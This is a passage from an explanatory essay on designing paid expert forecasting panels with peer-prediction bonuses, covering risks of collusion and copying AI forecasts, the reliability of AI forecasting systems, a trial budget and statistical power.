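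Using the median limits the damage from exaggeration. Suppose a panel's 20 honest probabilities are 1%, 2%, 3% and so on up to 20%. The median and mean are both 10.5%. If the five most worried experts all say 50%, the mean rises to 18.5%, but the median doesn't move because they were already above it. The median protects less against experts who hide their worries. If the same five said 0% because they feared regulation of their employers, the median would fall to 5.5%.

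Publishing answers anonymously would relieve some of the pressure experts face from employers and allies, but in a small field, colleagues may still recognize an expert from her written reasons.

Experts may also know each other so well that they don't need to do research. Karger and colleagues worry that forecasters will rely on stereotypes of the other team, for example by assuming that a group of China hawks is obsessed with biological war and copying that obsession. They would recruit superforecasters, who have a reputation for accuracy to protect, but many AI specialists are better known for their opinions than for accurate forecasts.

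Two friends on opposite panels can hardly move the median of a 20-person panel by themselves, but one can tell the other how the discussion is going. For an expert who would otherwise be 10 points off, knowing every median in advance is worth $60 under the first bonus and $600 under the stronger one, so the bonus that gives experts more reason to do research also gives them more reason to cheat. Karger and colleagues suggest monitoring discussions, or scoring people against randomly chosen individuals on other teams. Scoring against individuals makes a leaked median less useful, but it also makes each expert's pay depend more on luck.

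Payment could even make experts less careful. Lehmann warns that it may interfere with their own wish to be accurate. Karger and colleagues think this happens only under narrow conditions, and that rewards can strengthen motivation if people see them as recognition of an achievement. But experts seem unlikely to see a deduction for misjudging their colleagues that way.

### AI forecasting systems

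Panel members can also ask an AI system for its forecast, and these systems improved quickly during 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead, and projected that AI might pass them by mid-2027. In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI had caught up with superforecasters, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

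Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity here means the institute could not statistically distinguish the two groups on its own questions. The author, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says the recent tournaments were more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests. The best systems now seem to forecast ordinary short-run questions about as well as the best people.

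AI forecasting systems also cost far less than human teams. In mid-2026, Astral Codex Ten asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The answer took five minutes and cost eight dollars, while hiring a human team for such a question would cost tens of thousands. FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance, Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The close agreement doesn't show that the answers are right, because such systems usually run on the same few leading models and can read the same websites.

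This makes lazy answers much harder for the foundation to spot. An expert can buy forecasts for all 15 questions for $120, and top human forecasters already use AI to supplement their analysis. If an expert on one panel submits FutureSearch's answer and the other panel's median comes from Preseen's, the 1.8-point gap costs her 13 cents under the first bonus. If 11 members of each panel enter the same system's answer, both medians equal that answer, whatever the other nine know. The foundation would see two separate panels agree exactly, and would have paid them for forecasts it could have bought for $120.

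The panel's organizer cannot enforce a ban on AI use by experts working at home. It can run the leading systems and use their forecast as $m$ in the formula above, so that experts earn nothing by repeating it. It can also ask the experts where they think the system is wrong and why, preferably after they have given their own first answer.

Using an AI system as the reference instead of the other panel would have some advantages. The system wouldn't gain by matching the experts or have personal ties to them, and the foundation could wait to run it until they had all answered. But experts could buy a nearly identical forecast beforehand and match it without doing any research. The system would also have no information about Maya's internal trial.

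The systems have no record on distant questions either. Astral Codex Ten notes that there is less evidence on how they handle long-run and unusual events. The same two systems put the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI at 1% and 2.2%. The blog's author, whose movement is working for such a treaty, did not accept the numbers and pointed out that AI experts have sometimes predicted AI progress better than superforecasters. An expert who distrusts the reference in this way has no reason to expect her honest answer to match it.

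Questions about the effects of policies are harder still. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. Experts the author consulted thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. For now, AI systems are a better reference for questions about the next year than for the foundation's 15.

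### A comparison group and the budget

To learn whether the peer bonus has any effect, the foundation needs a group without it. It could recruit 20 more experts and pay each a flat $4,400, the average that the others receive in fees and bonuses. Both groups would have the same held-back payment for accuracy, so the peer bonus would be the only difference between them.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Flat fees for the two panels (40 × $2,000) | $80,000 |
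| Peer bonuses, if predictions are typically 10 points off (40 × $2,400) | $96,000 |
| Flat-fee group (20 × $4,400) | $88,000 |
| Held back for accuracy, at most (60 × $1,500) | $90,000 |
| Forecasts from two AI systems (30 × $8) | $240 |
| Total | $354,240 |

The total leaves out the cost of staff and of writing questions. Paying only for improvements on published or AI forecasts would change the cost of the bonuses.

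Sixty experts are too few to measure a modest gain in accuracy. The margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 0.54 standard deviations, but reciprocal scoring improved average accuracy by only 0.12 standard deviations in the 2021 experiment. To measure a difference that small, the foundation would need more than 500 people in each group. LEAP's first three surveys had only 339 experts.

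The foundation could instead randomly choose which questions carry a bonus for each expert, then compare the expert's work on questions with and without one. This removes differences between experts, but they might neglect the questions without a bonus, which would make the bonus look more effective than it is. The foundation can see right away how long experts spend and how well they explain their answers. To test accuracy, it would have to add questions whose outcomes will be known within a year.

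To check honesty on such questions, Lehmann suggests that the researchers offer each expert a fair bet on the real outcome after she has answered. If she says 30% but bets as if she believed 50%, she probably didn't report her belief. He would also ask participants whether they expect the others to be honest, since every peer-based scheme depends on that.

### The case for trying

Lehmann concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet recommend these schemes for use in science, policy or business. He found the evidence too sparse and weak, mainly because people do not understand how the payments work, and called for more trials. He also noted at least six times that the participants in a study had barely done better than chance. Payments cannot draw out knowledge that people don't have, so many of the disappointing experiments provide little evidence about how the schemes would work with specialists.

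Karger and colleagues argued in 2022 that reciprocal scoring was worth trying because of its potential benefits. In their example, an engineered pandemic has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity, and ordinary expert advice lowers the chance to 8%. They assume that reciprocal scoring would improve the forecasts, the questions, the explanations and the choice of policy by 10% to 30% each, and that these gains would multiply, lowering the chance to 5.7%. They calculate that the extra reduction of 2.3 percentage points, applied to a billion lives, would save 23 million lives in expectation.

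They admit that these improvements are guesses, and they note in a footnote that a badly run step would make the result worse. The same calculation would favor any method assumed to improve advice by a fifth, including a better-organized panel paid a flat fee.

Their argument about feedback is more convincing. Experts can find out within days how well they predicted the other panel's forecasts, even on a question about 2040. Karger and colleagues would consider these scores an imperfect substitute for accuracy, and would trust them only if using them reduced noise or bias in the forecasts or helped to predict real outcomes. The foundation can start checking this with questions that resolve in the first year.

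A trial also costs little more than a panel the sponsor might run anyway. Paying all 60 experts a flat $4,400 would cost $264,000, the same as the fees and bonuses in the table. The foundation should decide in advance what result would make it drop the bonus. If experts with the bonus spend no more time on the questions and explain their answers no better than those without it, a second year of bonuses would be hard to justify.
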